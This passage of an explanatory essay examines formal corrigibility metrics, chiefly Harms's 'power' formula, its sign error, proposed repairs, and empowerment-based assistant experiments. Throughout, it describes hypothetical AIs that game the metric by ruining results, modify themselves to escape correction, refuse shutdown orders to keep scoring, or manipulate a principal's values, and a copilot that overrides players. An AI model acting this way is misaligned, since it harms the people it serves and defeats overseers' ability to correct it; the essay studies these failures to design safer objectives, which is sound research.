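Harms had thought that obedience would maximise this. To do well in the first term, the AI has to serve v, the values behind the order. In the baseline, the face and the order both reflect v′, so the AI has no information about v and cannot deliberately act against it. He reasoned that if the AI disobeyed there anyway, it would risk disobeying in the first term too. Obeying every order therefore looked like the best policy, even for an AI that knew perfectly what Alice wants.

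The measure is flawed because it lets the AI tell the two terms apart. In the baseline, the order always matches the wishes the AI can read, but in the first term the order and wishes are drawn separately and match only by chance. An AI can check whether they match, then follow one rule when they do and another when they don't.

If v and v′ are the same, the two halves of the formula cancel, whatever the AI does. If they differ, the AI gains by giving v what she ordered and by making f(v′, v′) as bad as possible by v's standards. It chooses f(v′, v′) without knowing who v is, but it can ruin dinner, which every Alice hates. The AI therefore obeys when the order and the wish differ, and ruins dinner when they match.

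In the simplified palace, a third of the pairs match and contribute nothing. Each of the rest contributes 100 − (−100) = 200, so the score is

(2/3) × 200 = 133.3.

This score is twice that of the obedient servants, and no policy can score higher on this scale. Burning the bakery also scores 133.3. The formula therefore gives the same score to a kitchen that brings Alice the pizza she ordered and one that ruins her dinner every night.

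The AI ruins Alice's dinner every night because, in real use, people mostly ask for what they want. It obeys her when her order doesn't match her preference, and such mismatches occur almost entirely inside the calculation. Slips of the tongue help only slightly. If each Alice orders her favourite 90% of the time and each of the other dishes 5% of the time, the ruining AI scores 113.3 and the obedient servants 56.7. It ruins nine dinners in ten and at the tenth serves the dish Alice named by mistake, so she never eats her favourite.

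Harms describes how a very capable AI would follow the same policy. It would do whatever a being with typical values would recoil from. It could easily start by altering itself so that nobody could correct it, and then turning as much of the universe as possible into garbage. He also lists torture as a possibility.

Despite its faults, the null-action difference would have given this AI a very low score. If Alice makes no slips and the kitchen picks a dish at random when she is silent, acting is worth −100 and silence 33.3, so the difference is −133.3. The calculation uses her real wishes, so it includes the case in which her order matches her wish. Channel capacity would not reveal the problem. With her wishes fixed at pizza, her three orders bring ruin, cake and broccoli, so she can still choose between three results.

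### Which baselines an AI can lower

Because of this error, Harms now recommends extreme caution about putting a minus sign in front of any term meant to reflect a person's values, even hypothetical ones. An AI that maximises the whole expression has a reason to make that term as low as it can, which means producing a result that a person with those values would hate.

Subtracting the same number from every policy's score is harmless, though, because it leaves the policies' order unchanged, and an AI choosing among them behaves just as it would have without the subtraction. Harms's 2024 proposal, for example, credited an AI only with the power its principal has beyond what she would have had under the null policy, in which the AI never acts. Her power under the null policy is the same whichever policy the AI adopts, so the AI cannot gain by lowering it. The difference rewards used to train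 teams of agents are safe for the same reason.

The baseline in the power formula is different because it contains f, the policy the AI is choosing. A baseline can therefore be part of an AI's goal if the AI's choice of policy doesn't change it. That condition is hard to combine with Harms's reason for the subtraction, which was to make a score of zero match his intuitive idea of being powerless. Whether Alice is powerless depends on how the kitchen responds to other orders, which the AI decides.

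A reader suggested subtracting only half of the baseline, expecting this to stop the AI from ruining everything. In the simplified palace, this narrowly fails because the two options tie. Obedient servants score 100 − 16.7 = 83.3, and the ruining AI scores 33.3 + 50 = 83.3. With more than three kinds of Alice, matches are rarer in the first term and ruin scores higher again. With a hundred dishes and a hundred Alices, each with her own favourite, the ruining AI would score 148 and the obedient servants 99.5.

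### Dropping the subtraction

The simplest repair is to keep the first term and discard the baseline. Harms calls the result power′ ("power prime"):

power′ = E[v(f(v′, v))].

Obedient servants now score 100. The ruining AI scores (2/3) × 100 − (1/3) × 100 = 33.3, because it can no longer raise its score by spoiling the baseline. An AI that reads Alice's wishes and ignores her orders also scores 33.3, since it serves the favourite under v′ while the result is rated under v. Burning the bakery no longer gives an AI an advantage either, since it scores 100, the same as plain obedience.

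However, a score of zero no longer marks the absence of power. The cook who makes pizza every night gives nobody any power over dinner, yet he scores 33.3. In a palace with ten dishes and ten kinds of Alice, he would score 10. A reader therefore couldn't tell whether a score of 33.3 described a powerless queen in a good palace or a fairly powerful one in a bad palace. Subtracting a fixed 33.3 would restore the zero in this palace, but it would not change what the AI does.

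The subtraction also cancelled everything that Alice would have received whatever she ordered, which a fixed number can't do. Suppose the kitchen learns to make a banquet that all three Alices rate at 95. Serving it every night, whatever anyone orders, earns 95 − 95 = 0 under the original measure and 95 under power′. If the Alices order their favourites only 90% of the time, perfect obedience is worth 90. An AI maximising power′ would therefore serve the banquet and ignore their orders.

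Harms's own objection is that when Alice's order does not identify what she wants, power′ gives the AI a reason to choose whatever most of the values in Q would favour. If she asks for "something warm", and that fits pizza and broccoli equally well, either dish is worth 50 on average, so a banquet that everyone rates at 60 is the better choice. This is harmless in a kitchen, but many different goals are easier to reach with more money, computers and influence, so an AI with an unclear instruction might gather power for itself until somebody clarified it. Harms regards that as incorrigible behaviour and found the idea worrying, even though the AI would also have a reason to help its principal express herself, because a clear order is worth 100 to it and an unclear one only 60.

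Another way to get a meaningful zero is to use a scale that doesn't require subtraction. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* does this with an axiom. A person's ability to attain a goal is 0 exactly when she has no chance of reaching it, and it is never above 1. Adding a goal that she can't reach leaves her total power unchanged. An AI with this objective has no comparison case to make worse, so it gains nothing by making dinner worse for an Alice with other tastes. However, the scale is coarser than Harms's. If Alice's goal is pizza, cake and a ruined dinner both count as failure, and the AI has a reason to prefer the cake only if the list of goals includes something like "an edible dinner". The measure also still relies on the AI not being able to observe her goal.

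### A third draw of values

Harms's other repair keeps the subtraction but stops the AI from recognising the baseline. It adds a third set of values, v*, drawn from Q separately from the other two:

power* = E[v(f(v′, v))] − E[v(f(v*, v′))].

In the baseline, somebody with values v′ gives the order while the kitchen reads v*. Orders and wishes now match equally rarely in both terms of the difference, so the AI can no longer identify the baseline by a match. This scores each policy as if the AI had no idea what the person ordering really wanted.

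This removes the reward for ruin. The ruining AI still gets 33.3 in the first term. In the baseline, a third of the orders match the wishes by chance and bring a rating of −100. The other two thirds bring the named dish, which a randomly chosen Alice rates at 33.3 on average. The baseline is therefore −33.3 + 22.2 = −11.1, and the ruining AI scores 33.3 − (−11.1) = 44.4. Obedient servants score 66.7, and the AI that only reads wishes scores 0.

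But the kitchen that burns the bakery still scores 133.3. For each order, power* in effect takes the rating of the person who gave it and subtracts the average rating across everyone in Q. An AI can increase this difference by pleasing the person who ordered or by hurting everyone else. Harms noticed this problem in 2024, and the third draw does not fix it.

| Kitchen | Power | Power′ | Power* | What an Alice who orders her favourite receives |
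|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obeys every order | 66.7 | 100 | 66.7 | 100 |
| Obeys on a mismatch, ruins dinner on a match | 133.3 | 33.3 | 44.4 | −100 |
| Reads her wishes and ignores her orders | 0 | 33.3 | 0 | 100 |
| Obeys, and spoils the result for everyone else | 133.3 | 100 | 133.3 | 100 |
| Pizza every night | 0 | 33.3 | 0 | 33.3 on average |

Harms complained that power* makes the formula more complicated, keeps the minus sign, and doesn't cleanly express what people mean by power. His more basic objection was that the third draw, which was meant to cut the arrow that runs directly from Alice's values to the AI's behaviour, cuts it only in the formula and not in the world. If designers choose a policy on the assumption that the AI can't tell what Alice wants, and then run it in a palace where it can, the calculation no longer describes what will happen. Harms concluded that it isn't enough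 to assume the AI can't see the principal's wishes, and that it has to learn to disregard them except as her actions express them.

The arithmetic is another reason to agree with him. Both repairs penalise ruin only in proportion to how often the order and the wish happen to match in the calculation. They match a third of the time with three kinds of Alice, but only once in a hundred draws with a hundred kinds, so the penalty nearly disappears.

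| Measure | 3 kinds of Alice: obedient | 3 kinds of Alice: ruins on a match | 100 kinds of Alice: obedient | 100 kinds of Alice: ruins on a match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power | 66.7 | 133.3 | 99 | 198 |
| Power′ | 100 | 33.3 | 100 | 98 |
| Power* | 66.7 | 44.4 | 99 | 98 |

An AI that ruins every real dinner in the larger palace loses two points out of a hundred under power′ and about one under power*. Obedience still scores higher, but by so little that a small error in the AI's estimates, or a small gain elsewhere, could reverse the order. People have far more than a hundred possible sets of values, so the margin in a realistic case could be even smaller.

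The weakness comes from the same mismatched orders that made local power work. A score made up almost entirely of mismatches reflects very little of what happens on ordinary evenings, when Alice asks for what she wants. Giving the matched cases more weight would restore the penalty for ruin. It would also return some credit to the monitoring AI, which does very well in those cases.

### Seventeen months

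Harms decided to keep the formalism only as a cautionary tale. He still considers corrigibility as an AI's sole goal a promising target compared with full alignment to human values, but he says his most important update is not to trust his formulas. He also counts the episode as very weak evidence that a sign error could cause suffering on an enormous scale.

A few lines of algebra are enough to show the flaw, but it went uncorrected for seventeen months. Harms had warned readers in 2024 that the formalism was certainly wrong in some ways and that he probably could not see all its faults. He says that none of the researchers who read the work seemed to notice this one, that not many people had checked the mathematics, and that as far as he knows no other researcher at MIRI had examined it seriously. He found the flaw himself while working through a toy example that a reader had asked about.

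In June 2025, five months before the correction, Potham and Harms proposed reinforcement learning on a formal corrigibility metric as one of their training methods, citing Harms's 2024 work for the metric. They planned to have agents maximise such a metric with simulated principals, then use the successful runs to train language models. A faithful implementation of the 2024 formula would have counted ruined results as successes if the agents could read their principals' values and had some way to ruin the results.

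A commenter on the correction proposed that researchers publish more of their broken ideas as exercises. The author would present the idea and why it once seemed hopeful, say that it contains a dangerous flaw, and invite readers to find it before looking at the answer. The choice of example would matter, because none of the three dishes in Harms's original dinner is one that most people would hate, so an AI limited to them cannot raise its score by serving such a dish. The flaw appears only when somebody adds a fourth result that nobody wants.

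## Which values to average over, and how to stop the AI changing them

Every version of Harms's measure, including the two repairs, compares Alice with hypothetical people whose values come from a fixed distribution Q. Harms avoids using P, the distribution believed to be true, because that could reward the AI for changing what Alice is likely to want. A drawback of Q is that it gives the broccoli lovers a third of the weight even if hardly any real queen loves broccoli best.

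### Random wishes and certain wishes

Take the simplified palace again, with obedient servants and three kinds of Alice, and suppose that P now supplies both the values that rate the dinner and the values behind the baseline order. Average power becomes

power = 100 × (the probability that two draws from P have different favourites).

If the three kinds are equally likely, Alice's power is 66.7, as before. If she has a 90% chance of loving pizza and a 5% chance of loving each of the other dishes, two draws differ only 18.5% of the time, so her power is 18.5. An AI could therefore more than triple her score by making each dish equally likely to be her favourite, without making the servants obey her any better.

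If Alice is certain to love pizza, v′ always equals v, and her power is 0 however well the servants obey. Harms describes this as a kind of fatalism, because the calculation no longer treats her choices as depending on her values. When power is negative, an AI can raise the score by making her values certain. Suppose instead that the kitchen swaps every order so that no kind of Alice gets her favourite. With three equally likely kinds of Alice, power is 0 − 33.3 = −33.3, because an order based on v′ would bring her favourite a third of the time. An AI that could not retrain the staff could still lift the score to 0 by making sure that Alice loved only pizza, although she would still get the wrong dish every night.

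Fixing Q in advance removes both temptations, because nothing the AI does to real people can change Q.

### Simple values or typical ones

Harms's dinner example spreads Q evenly over whole-number ratings. This does not work in the wider world, where there are infinitely many possible sets of values. He proposes weighting them by simplicity, so that values with shorter descriptions are more probable. He describes the probability as inversely proportional to complexity, but over an infinite set those weights would add up to infinity. Information theorists usually halve the probability for each extra bit of description. Harms calls the choice of simplicity somewhat arbitrary. For his purpose, it matters mainly that somebody specifies Q beforehand.

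Any fixed Q would prevent the tampering, but the choice of Q also decides whose orders count. Under the halving rule, tastes that take 20 more bits to describe get about a millionth of the weight. "Pizza every night" is short, but a real person's tastes take longer to describe, because she may want pizza but not two nights running, and cake on birthdays. A kitchen that served every simple Alice perfectly and ignored the complicated ones would lose almost no average power, even though real people's tastes are complicated. The length of a description also depends on the language chosen for it. One advantage of favouring simplicity is that wanting the AI switched off is easy to describe in most languages, so that wish would get a fair weight even if people rarely have it.

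A commenter on Harms's 2025 correction suggested treating values as fairly short-term goals, learning which such goals people tend to have, and using that learned prior instead of Q. (A prior is a distribution adopted before seeing the evidence, here Alice's order.) The commenter proposed this for power′, the repair that drops the subtraction, and was not sure it would work. The learned prior would help with unclear orders such as "something warm", because the AI would choose what people who say that usually want. The AI would also have less reason to gather power while it waited for a clearer order, because power is of little use for a goal such as dinner at seven.

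Somebody would have to freeze the learned prior, however, because if the AI kept updating it from people's behaviour, it would become P again. Under power′, P no longer rewards randomness, because obedient servants score 100 whatever the distribution. But the score of the cook who makes pizza every night is 100 multiplied by the share of Alices who love pizza, so he could raise it from 33.3 to 100 by making all of them love it. Harms describes the same danger in an AI whose goal is to help its principal get what she wants. It might manipulate her into wanting something easy to supply, such as paperclips.

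A frozen prior would also give little weight to rare orders. Suppose one request in 10,000 is an order to shut down. If ratings run from −100 to 100, an AI that ignored every such order would lose at most 200 / 10,000 = 0.02 points under power′. Designers could raise the weight of those orders by hand, but they would then have to decide how much each possible correction should count.

### Empowerment multiplied by similarity

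With a fixed Q, the AI has no reason either to change Alice's values to raise the average or to leave them alone. Suppose a drug would cure her slips of the tongue and, as a side effect, make her love broccoli instead of pizza. With obedient servants and Harms's original Q, average power rises from 42.7 to 50.2, because every hypothetical Alice can now say what she means. The change in her actual tastes does not affect the average. Harms wrote in 2024 that an AI maximising power alone would reshape its principal's values entirely if that increased her power.

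His remedy starts by comparing the AI's policy, π, with the null policy, π₀:

empowerment(π) = E[power(x), with x from P(X | π)] − E[power(x), with x from P(X | π₀)].

Doing nothing thus returns as a baseline, but it is now the AI that does nothing. Harms then multiplies empowerment by the similarity of people's values under the two policies:

corrigibility(π) = empowerment(π) × sim(P(V | π), P(V | π₀)).

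Similarity is 1 if the two distributions of values are identical and 0 if they do not overlap. It uses P because the aim is to protect the values that people actually have. One formula that Harms suggests is sim = e^(−D), where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another:

D = Σ P(v | π) × ln[P(v | π) / P(v | π₀)].

Harms had earlier sketched a points system with a fixed penalty for manipulation. But almost any action would have incurred the full penalty, since it has some tiny chance of changing a person's values. He does not know how much empowerment should compensate for a given change in values, so he multiplies the two quantities, and a policy needs both to be high to score well.

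Suppose that Alice would have careless servants if the AI did nothing, with a 90% chance of loving pizza and 5% for each of the other dishes. The table compares four policies. The nutrition lesson moves 20 percentage points from pizza to broccoli, and the drug exchanges the chances of those two dishes. (Harms gave no such figures.)

| AI's policy | Average power | Empowerment | Similarity | Score |
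|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does nothing | 23.5 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Makes the servants obedient | 42.7 | 19.2 | 1 | 19.2 |
| Makes them obedient and teaches Alice about nutrition | 42.7 | 19.2 | 0.797 | 15.3 |
| Makes them obedient and gives Alice the drug | 50.2 | 26.7 | 0.086 | 2.3 |

The similarity factor makes the drug a bad choice, as Harms intended. But once similarity multiplies the difference, the subtracted baseline can affect which policy wins. Suppose one policy raises Alice's power to 30 and leaves her values alone, while another raises it to 42.7 but changes her values, with a similarity of 0.6. If she would have had no power without the AI, the policies score 30 and 25.6, so the AI leaves her values alone. If she would have had 23.5, they score 6.5 and 11.5, so the AI changes them. The more power she would have had without the AI, the more readily it changes her values for the same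 gain in power.

The product also fails when empowerment is negative, because a low similarity then raises the score toward zero. This doesn't matter if the AI can always choose the null policy, which scores 0. But a training process that had to rank two harmful policies might give a higher rank to the one that also changed Alice's values.

### A world in which the AI never acts

In the table, the AI loses 3.9 points for the nutrition lesson even if Alice asked for it and was glad of what she learned. Harms acknowledged this fault when he published the formula, giving the example of a conversation about the history of philosophy that could change someone's values in ways she would endorse on reflection. He added that the AI might even brainwash its principal to undo whatever its actions had taught her.

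A commenter raised a worse case, in which other people are trying to manipulate the principal. Suppose that under the null policy, where the AI does nothing, a rival court would persuade Alice to love broccoli. An AI that keeps the rivals away then has a similarity of only 0.086, and its score falls from 19.2 to less than 2, while an AI that lets them in keeps the 19.2. Harms agreed that the formula has this fault, and thought it would also stop the AI from giving Alice a fortress in which to protect herself. In the extreme case, Harms thought, the AI might manipulate her on the rivals' behalf.

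It is also hard to say what the world would be like if the AI never acted. Harms thinks people would probably deactivate the useless AI and build another. If the replacement would gradually change their values, the real AI has a reason to make the same changes.

Harms replied to the commenter by shortening the null policy to a moment. If a quantum coin gave the AI a 1 in 10³⁰ chance, each minute, of freezing for that minute, P(V | π₀) would be the AI's estimate of what Alice would value if it had just frozen, which is almost exactly what she values now. The AI can build the fortress when she asks for it, because one minute's inaction would hardly change her values. Over a year, the fortress may make her values very different from what they would have been without the AI, but the formula no longer includes that comparison.

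Comparing values over short intervals works poorly when they change slowly. Suppose the AI moves 0.05 percentage points of probability from pizza to broccoli every minute. The similarity at each step stays above 0.99999, yet after about 28 hours Alice's tastes have changed as much as the drug would have changed them. Under the Kullback–Leibler formula, halving a small step cuts its penalty to about a quarter. An AI can therefore make the total penalty for a change as small as it likes by splitting the change into enough steps.

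Another commenter proposed that each instruction should come with an approved amount of influence. If Alice said "teach me about philosophy", the AI could affect her values about as much as ordinary ways of teaching philosophy would, without steering her towards a conclusion or trying to keep her opinions unchanged. Harms thought something like this might work, but he worried about a propagandist who pays AIs to instil certain values in their principals. An AI might sell him its approved influence, so the approval would have to cover the kind of influence as well as the amount.

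The commenter who raised the problem of manipulation by others also objected more broadly that Harms's formula relies on knowing when somebody has manipulated human values, when corrigibility had seemed to offer a way to build safe AI without first understanding them. Harms conceded that the AI would need at least a rough understanding of people's values to avoid disrupting them. He still sees an advantage in corrigibility, because the designers don't have to supply that understanding in advance.

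### What research on side effects found

Researchers who wanted AIs to avoid unwanted side effects had already run into the trouble with baselines. Victoria Krakovna and colleagues introduced relative reachability in 2018. It penalises an AI for making states of the world harder to reach than they would have been in a baseline. Turner and colleagues developed a related method called attainable utility preservation, which gives the AI a set of auxiliary goals and penalises actions that change how well it could achieve them:

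penalty = Σ |value attainable after the action − value attainable after doing nothing|.

The sum runs over the auxiliary goals and uses the values that the AI itself could attain, so this method does not measure Alice's power. It penalises gains as well as losses, which discourages the AI from gathering power.

Their work, and later work on the same methods, showed that each baseline creates a different bad incentive. If the baseline is the world as the AI found it, the AI has a reason to prevent changes that people make. In one test environment, this meant taking sushi off a conveyor belt before a hungry person could eat it. If the baseline is a world in which the AI never acted, the AI has a reason to undo its own good work. It might rescue a vase from a conveyor belt, collect the reward, and then put the vase back to break, as it would have without the rescue.

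Comparing each action with doing nothing at that step avoids both problems, and Harms's one-minute freeze is a baseline of this kind. But it removes the AI's reason to repair delayed damage it has already set in motion. If the AI has left a door open and the wind is about to blow over a vase, doing nothing now leads to a broken vase. The baseline therefore includes the broken vase, and the AI gets no credit for closing the door.

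More recent work gives such penalties a smaller role. Nayebi, in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, adapts attainable utility preservation to an AI that is uncertain about the state of the world, and makes it one of five objectives. The other four are deference, preserving access to the off switch, truthfulness and a bounded reward for the task. The five are ranked in strict priority, so no gain on a lower objective can compensate for a loss on a higher one. Harms's product does permit such trades, because a policy that halves the similarity of Alice's values still scores higher if it more than doubles empowerment.

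### Better off with the AI on

Turner's idea of non-obstruction also compares a world containing the AI with one in which nobody turned it on, but it does so for one goal at a time. An AI is non-obstructive for a set of goals S if

V_g(on) ≥ V_g(off) for every goal g in S,

where V_g is the value that a person pursuing g can expect. In Turner's small example, people who leave the AI off can choose between doughnuts and dogs. If they turn it on, it picks pancakes, doughnuts or dogs for them. Whichever it picks, somebody with other preferences would have done better with the AI off. To avoid obstructing anyone, it has to leave people some control over the result.

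Non-obstruction doesn't weight different values, so nobody has to choose between simple values and typical ones. Somebody must still choose the set of goals S, and Turner would leave out goals such as torture. Suppose that without the AI, careless servants would give each of the three kinds of Alice in the simplified palace 70 points. An AI that gives 100 points each to the Alice who loves pizza and the Alice who loves cake, but 69 to the one who loves broccoli, raises the average but fails the test because the broccoli lover is worse off than she would be without it.

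The measure needs no separate factor for manipulation either. Turner gives the example of a shopper who asks an AI for advice about shoes and ends up with blue ones whatever she originally preferred. The AI has made her worse off by most of the preferences she might have started with. A drug that made a pizza lover order broccoli would also count as making her worse off, because the calculation still rates her dinner by her original preferences. It is harder to say whether someone is worse off when a good argument changes her mind. Turner accepts that an AI would have to know which kinds of persuasion are good for people.

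Turner assumes that the person's goal is private. If the AI could read it, the monitoring AI would pass, because every kind of Alice would get her favourite dish. He would find this less troubling than Harms does. He thinks people want corrigibility because it protects their ability to achieve their goals, and that in his simplified setting it doesn't matter whether the AI literally lets them correct it. In practice, he still favours an AI that people can correct, because nobody could easily verify that an AI helped with so many possible goals.

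The baseline is a weak point here too. If people who left this AI off would soon build another that killed everyone, an AI that killed them now would count as non-obstructive. A critic raised a less extreme case, in which people without the AI might mistakenly commit themselves to some narrow goal, such as a utopia for enthusiasts of 1980s hairstyles. Anyone who really wanted that would do extremely well, and a non-obstructive AI could not make them even slightly worse off, so it might have to lock in the mistake instead of pointing it out.

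Turner suggested allowing a small margin, so that the AI would have to preserve, say, 98% of what people could attain without it. The critic agreed that this would settle the likely cases. The broccoli lover's minimum would fall from 70 to 68.6, so the kitchen that gives her 69 would pass. Turner also said he meant non-obstruction to explain why people want corrigibility, not as a rule for choosing an AI's policy.

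### Tonight's Alice and tomorrow's

All these comparisons become harder when Alice's values change over time. Harms extends his model by giving her separate values and actions at each moment t, with one Domain that covers everything she might care about at any time. The simplest score is an average over T moments:

average corrigibility = (1/T) × Σ empowerment_t(π) × sim(P(V_t | π), P(V_t | π₀)).

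This gives every past and future Alice an equal claim on the AI. If the first Alice orders it to turn the world into paperclips, and that is the best way to empower her, it will always have a reason to continue, however many times she later orders it to stop. Harms was unsure whether this was good or bad, since it would also protect an order to make the world good if a later Alice with a brain tumour tried to cancel it.

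The problem is clearer with shutdown orders. Suppose the AI is to serve Alice for 30 evenings, adding 19.2 points of power on each, and tonight she orders it to shut down for good. If it refuses, it loses tonight's 19.2. If it obeys, it loses 19.2 on each of the other 29 evenings, or 557 in all, so it refuses. Telling the AI that she will never want it again would not change this, because the formula draws her future values from Q regardless of the evidence. For the same reason, the AI might refuse to spend resources that some future Alice could want.

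Harms therefore proposed giving more weight to the present, by weighting each moment by the probability that the AI assigns to its being now. An AI has to infer the time from clocks, memories and other observations. As it became more confident about the time, it would act almost entirely for the present Alice. In the shutdown example, it would obey once tonight had more than half of the total weight.

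An AI that gave tonight all the weight, however, would have no reason to protect tomorrow's values. After Alice ordered dinner, it could change what she would want the next day without affecting tonight's score. Harms suggests either spreading the weight a little over nearby moments, or having the AI serve the present principal with a penalty for manipulating past and future ones.

Harms gives the example of a man who wishes on Monday that he will want to exercise by Tuesday, but who doesn't trust an AI to rearrange his neurons. The AI might judge that rearranging them is the best way to fulfill his wish. Harms thinks a corrigible AI should follow the man's instructions and leave his brain alone, even if his mistrust is unjustified.

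A commenter asked whether an AI that cared only about the present would modify itself to keep serving today's principal for ever. Harms's intuition is that a corrigible AI would alert the principal to this possibility and let her decide. In his formula, the result depends on who else would have given the same order. He agrees that there is a problem if almost everyone in Q who would say "make paperclips" cares only about paperclips, because the AI would then have a reason to hold all later principals to that order. Simplicity weighting makes this more likely, since "as many paperclips as possible" is much easier to describe than the wishes of someone who needs a box of them by Friday.

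## Whether assistants should be trained on a measure of power

The faults in Harms's formula matter most if somebody trains an AI on it. Harms considers his formulas intractable at scale and thinks well-chosen examples of corrigible behaviour make a better training target. The formulas might still help people think about what they want from an AI, though opinions differ on how useful that is.

### Formulas and examples

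Queen Alice's dinner shows how quickly the calculation grows. Whole-number ratings from −100 to 100 for three dishes allow 201³, or about 8 million, sets of values. Average power compares these sets in pairs, of which there are about 66 trillion. Random sampling would make the averages manageable, but each sampled pair still needs a prediction that nobody can make for a real person over a year. It requires working out what a person with one set of values would do, and how the world would respond if she showed every sign of having another.

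Trainers who use examples can skip calculating a person's power. A language model has already learned something about what it means to follow an instruction or admit a mistake, so trainers can show it examples and hope that it generalises from them. One reviewer of Harms's series thinks most people underestimate the importance of the series, but had paid little attention to its formalism and found it unclear why a formalism would matter under current approaches to building AI.

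The case for exact definitions goes back to a 2015 paper by Soares and colleagues. They wrote down several candidate goals for an AI with a shutdown button, checked each against their requirements, and found that none met them all. Because the goals were exact, the researchers could find the failures on paper, before anyone built an AI able to exploit them. Harms likewise found the flaw in his own formula on paper. Nobody can check a collection of examples this way, because an AI's behaviour in a new case depends on how it generalises from them.

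The formula also helps to expose ambiguity in training examples. If the principal in every example orders what she wants, the examples fit the monitoring AI as well as they fit obedient servants. Trainers also need cases where her orders don't match what she wants, which Harms's second set of values, v′, describes. The formula is useful here even if no AI ever maximises it. Harms takes a similar view in 2026, giving formal mathematics a limited role in building today's AIs but considering it extremely valuable for testing intuitions.

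### A plan for training corrigible models

Potham and Harms propose both approaches. Besides reinforcement learning on a formal metric, they suggest fine-tuning models on written examples, training them on people's or other models' judgements of their answers, and giving them a written constitution devoted entirely to corrigibility. They also suggest having testers try to provoke incorrigible behaviour, then training the models against whatever the testers find.

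The sample training text replaces the word "corrigibility" with an invented synonym, "anapartistic", because language models associate "corrigibility" with ethical reasoning and with balancing many people's interests. In one example, an AI notices that the refrigerator door is open. It closes the door and tells its principal that it did, because the food can be warmed later if she wants it warm, but spoiled food can't be saved.

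In another example, the principal orders a pamphlet that denies the Holocaust, and the AI refuses and offers her accurate history instead. Potham and Harms count this as a failure because the AI is pursuing something other than her power, as it was with the donated cans. Elsewhere they call for technical limits that would block certain harmful actions whatever the principal orders.

They would then try the methods that worked on models ranging from 7 billion to more than 70 billion parameters, to find out whether models stay corrigible as they become more capable. In one planned test, the principal tells a model how to treat its other users, and later gives an order that conflicts with those instructions. A corrigible model should follow the new order. The monitoring AI could also pass this test, as long as the principal wanted what she ordered.

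The paper is a research agenda and reports no results. Evidence about the effects of training an assistant on a measure of power has to come from separate work, which uses measures related to channel capacity.

### Assistants that clear the way

In *AvE* (short for "assistance via empowerment"), Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020) wanted an assistant that could help people without working out their goals. In one of their examples, heavy objects block a person's hallway. A robot could carry her down the hallway, but they wanted it to move the objects and let her walk.

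In their first experiment, heavy blocks on a grid trapped a simulated person who was trying to reach a goal square. The assistant could move the blocks but didn't know the goal. To estimate her empowerment, it sampled 1,000 possible sequences of moves and took the logarithm of the number of different final arrangements of her and the blocks. Du and colleagues compared this assistant with others that inferred her goal from her movements. They ran 100 trials of each with the person walled in at the centre of the grid.

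| Assistant | Person reached her goal | Average steps when she did |
|---|---|---|
| Infers her goal from two candidates, one of them right | 100% | 2.57 |
| Infers her goal from two candidates, both wrong | 55% | 3.3 |
| Infers her goal, with every square a candidate | 50% | 2.27 |
| Raises her empowerment | 100% | 4.8 |

The assistants that inferred the person's goal failed by moving a block onto the real goal. The person then waited beside the block, so the assistant learned nothing new and neither made any more progress. The empowerment assistant was slower but never got stuck in this way.

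In the second experiment, twenty people played *Lunar Lander*, a difficult game in which players fire thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. A copilot that could not see the flags' positions could override their controls. Du and colleagues trained one copilot on the game's rewards alone and another with an added bonus for empowerment. Empowerment took too long to calculate during play, so to set the bonus, the program instead simulated ten random flights from the lander's current state and measured how widely their end points varied. Players landed successfully 17% of the time with the first copilot and 33% with the second.

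The substitute measures what the lander could do, regardless of who is flying it. A copilot that ignores the player can therefore earn the bonus as easily as one that obeys, as long as it keeps the lander in a state from which random flights would spread out widely. Something like this happened when Du and colleagues gave the bonus too much weight. The copilot tended to override the player and hover, and sometimes prevented the landing.

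The weight that worked best was only 0.001, and even then players succeeded more often but did not clearly have more control. When asked whether they had enough control over the lander, players gave the empowerment copilot 4.7 out of 7 and the other copilot 3.6, but the difference was no longer significant after correcting for the number of questions. Some said that the lander was steadier but that they had less control over its sideways thrusters.

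### Learning power from a record of behaviour

Simulating random futures becomes impractical in a complicated world. Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, replaced the simulations with learning. They measure effective empowerment, their term for the mutual information between a person's present action and some later state of the world. Unlike channel capacity, it weights actions by how often the person actually takes them.

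The estimate comes from a guessing task. A program receives a moment from a recorded episode and a batch of later states, and learns to pick out the state that followed. Only one of the program's two versions also receives the person's action at that moment. If the action makes the correct state much easier to identify, it carries a lot of information about that state. The assistant's reward is the difference between the two versions' scores.

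On the grid with only two blocks, this method did about as well as Du and colleagues' but learned more slowly. With more blocks, it did much better than the older method, which did worse than an assistant that moved at random. Myers and colleagues also tested their method on *Overcooked*, a game in which two cooks share a kitchen. In a cramped room, their assistant and a simulated partner scored 91.3, compared with 69.3 for a random assistant and 5.1 for the older method. In a ring-shaped kitchen, the scores were 8.4, 6.0 and 5.7, in the same order. No real people took part in these tests.

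Myers and colleagues prove that, over a long enough horizon and under certain assumptions, effective empowerment sets a lower limit on how well people achieve their goals on average. One assumption is that people's goals are spread evenly over everything that could happen, so the guarantee depends on a distribution of values, as Harms's average power does. They also warn that an assistant might oppose choices that narrow a person's options. For example, it might discourage people from having children because a new baby limits where a family can go on holiday.

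For the monitoring AI, the trouble lies in the use of recorded behaviour. Consider again the many queens, a third of whom prefer each dish, and compare obedient servants with an AI that always serves a queen's favourite whatever she orders. The table gives the mutual information between orders and dishes, first as an estimator would calculate it without information about the queens' wishes, and then with their wishes included in the description of the situation. (These are new calculations from the definition.)

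| | Obedient servants (bits) | Monitoring AI (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Wishes left out, 10% of orders are slips | 1.58 | 1.02 |
| Wishes left out, no slips | 1.58 | 1.58 |
| Wishes included, 10% of orders are slips | 0.57 | 0 |
| Wishes included, no slips | 0 | 0 |

If the estimator leaves out the queens' wishes, it gives the AI credit for a correlation, and if the queens never misspeak, the AI scores as highly as the servants. Including the wishes removes that credit, but then the servants' whole score comes from the queens' mistakes, because once we know what a queen wants, her order adds information about her dinner only when she misspeaks. If the queens never misspeak, the servants score 0 even though they obey perfectly.

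Collecting more dinners would not help, because the queens' orders and wishes would still be correlated. Du and colleagues' grid experiment avoided this difficulty by sampling possible moves instead of relying on those the person chose. But it needed a simulator, which Myers and colleagues were trying to do without.

### Leaving the decisions to the programmer

Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, applied effective empowerment to language models. To their knowledge, nobody had trained language-model agents this way before. Their assistant suggests code as a programmer types, and the programmer can accept or reject each suggestion. Such assistants often write too much, so the programmer accepts a long block and then has to repair the part based on a wrong guess about what she wanted.

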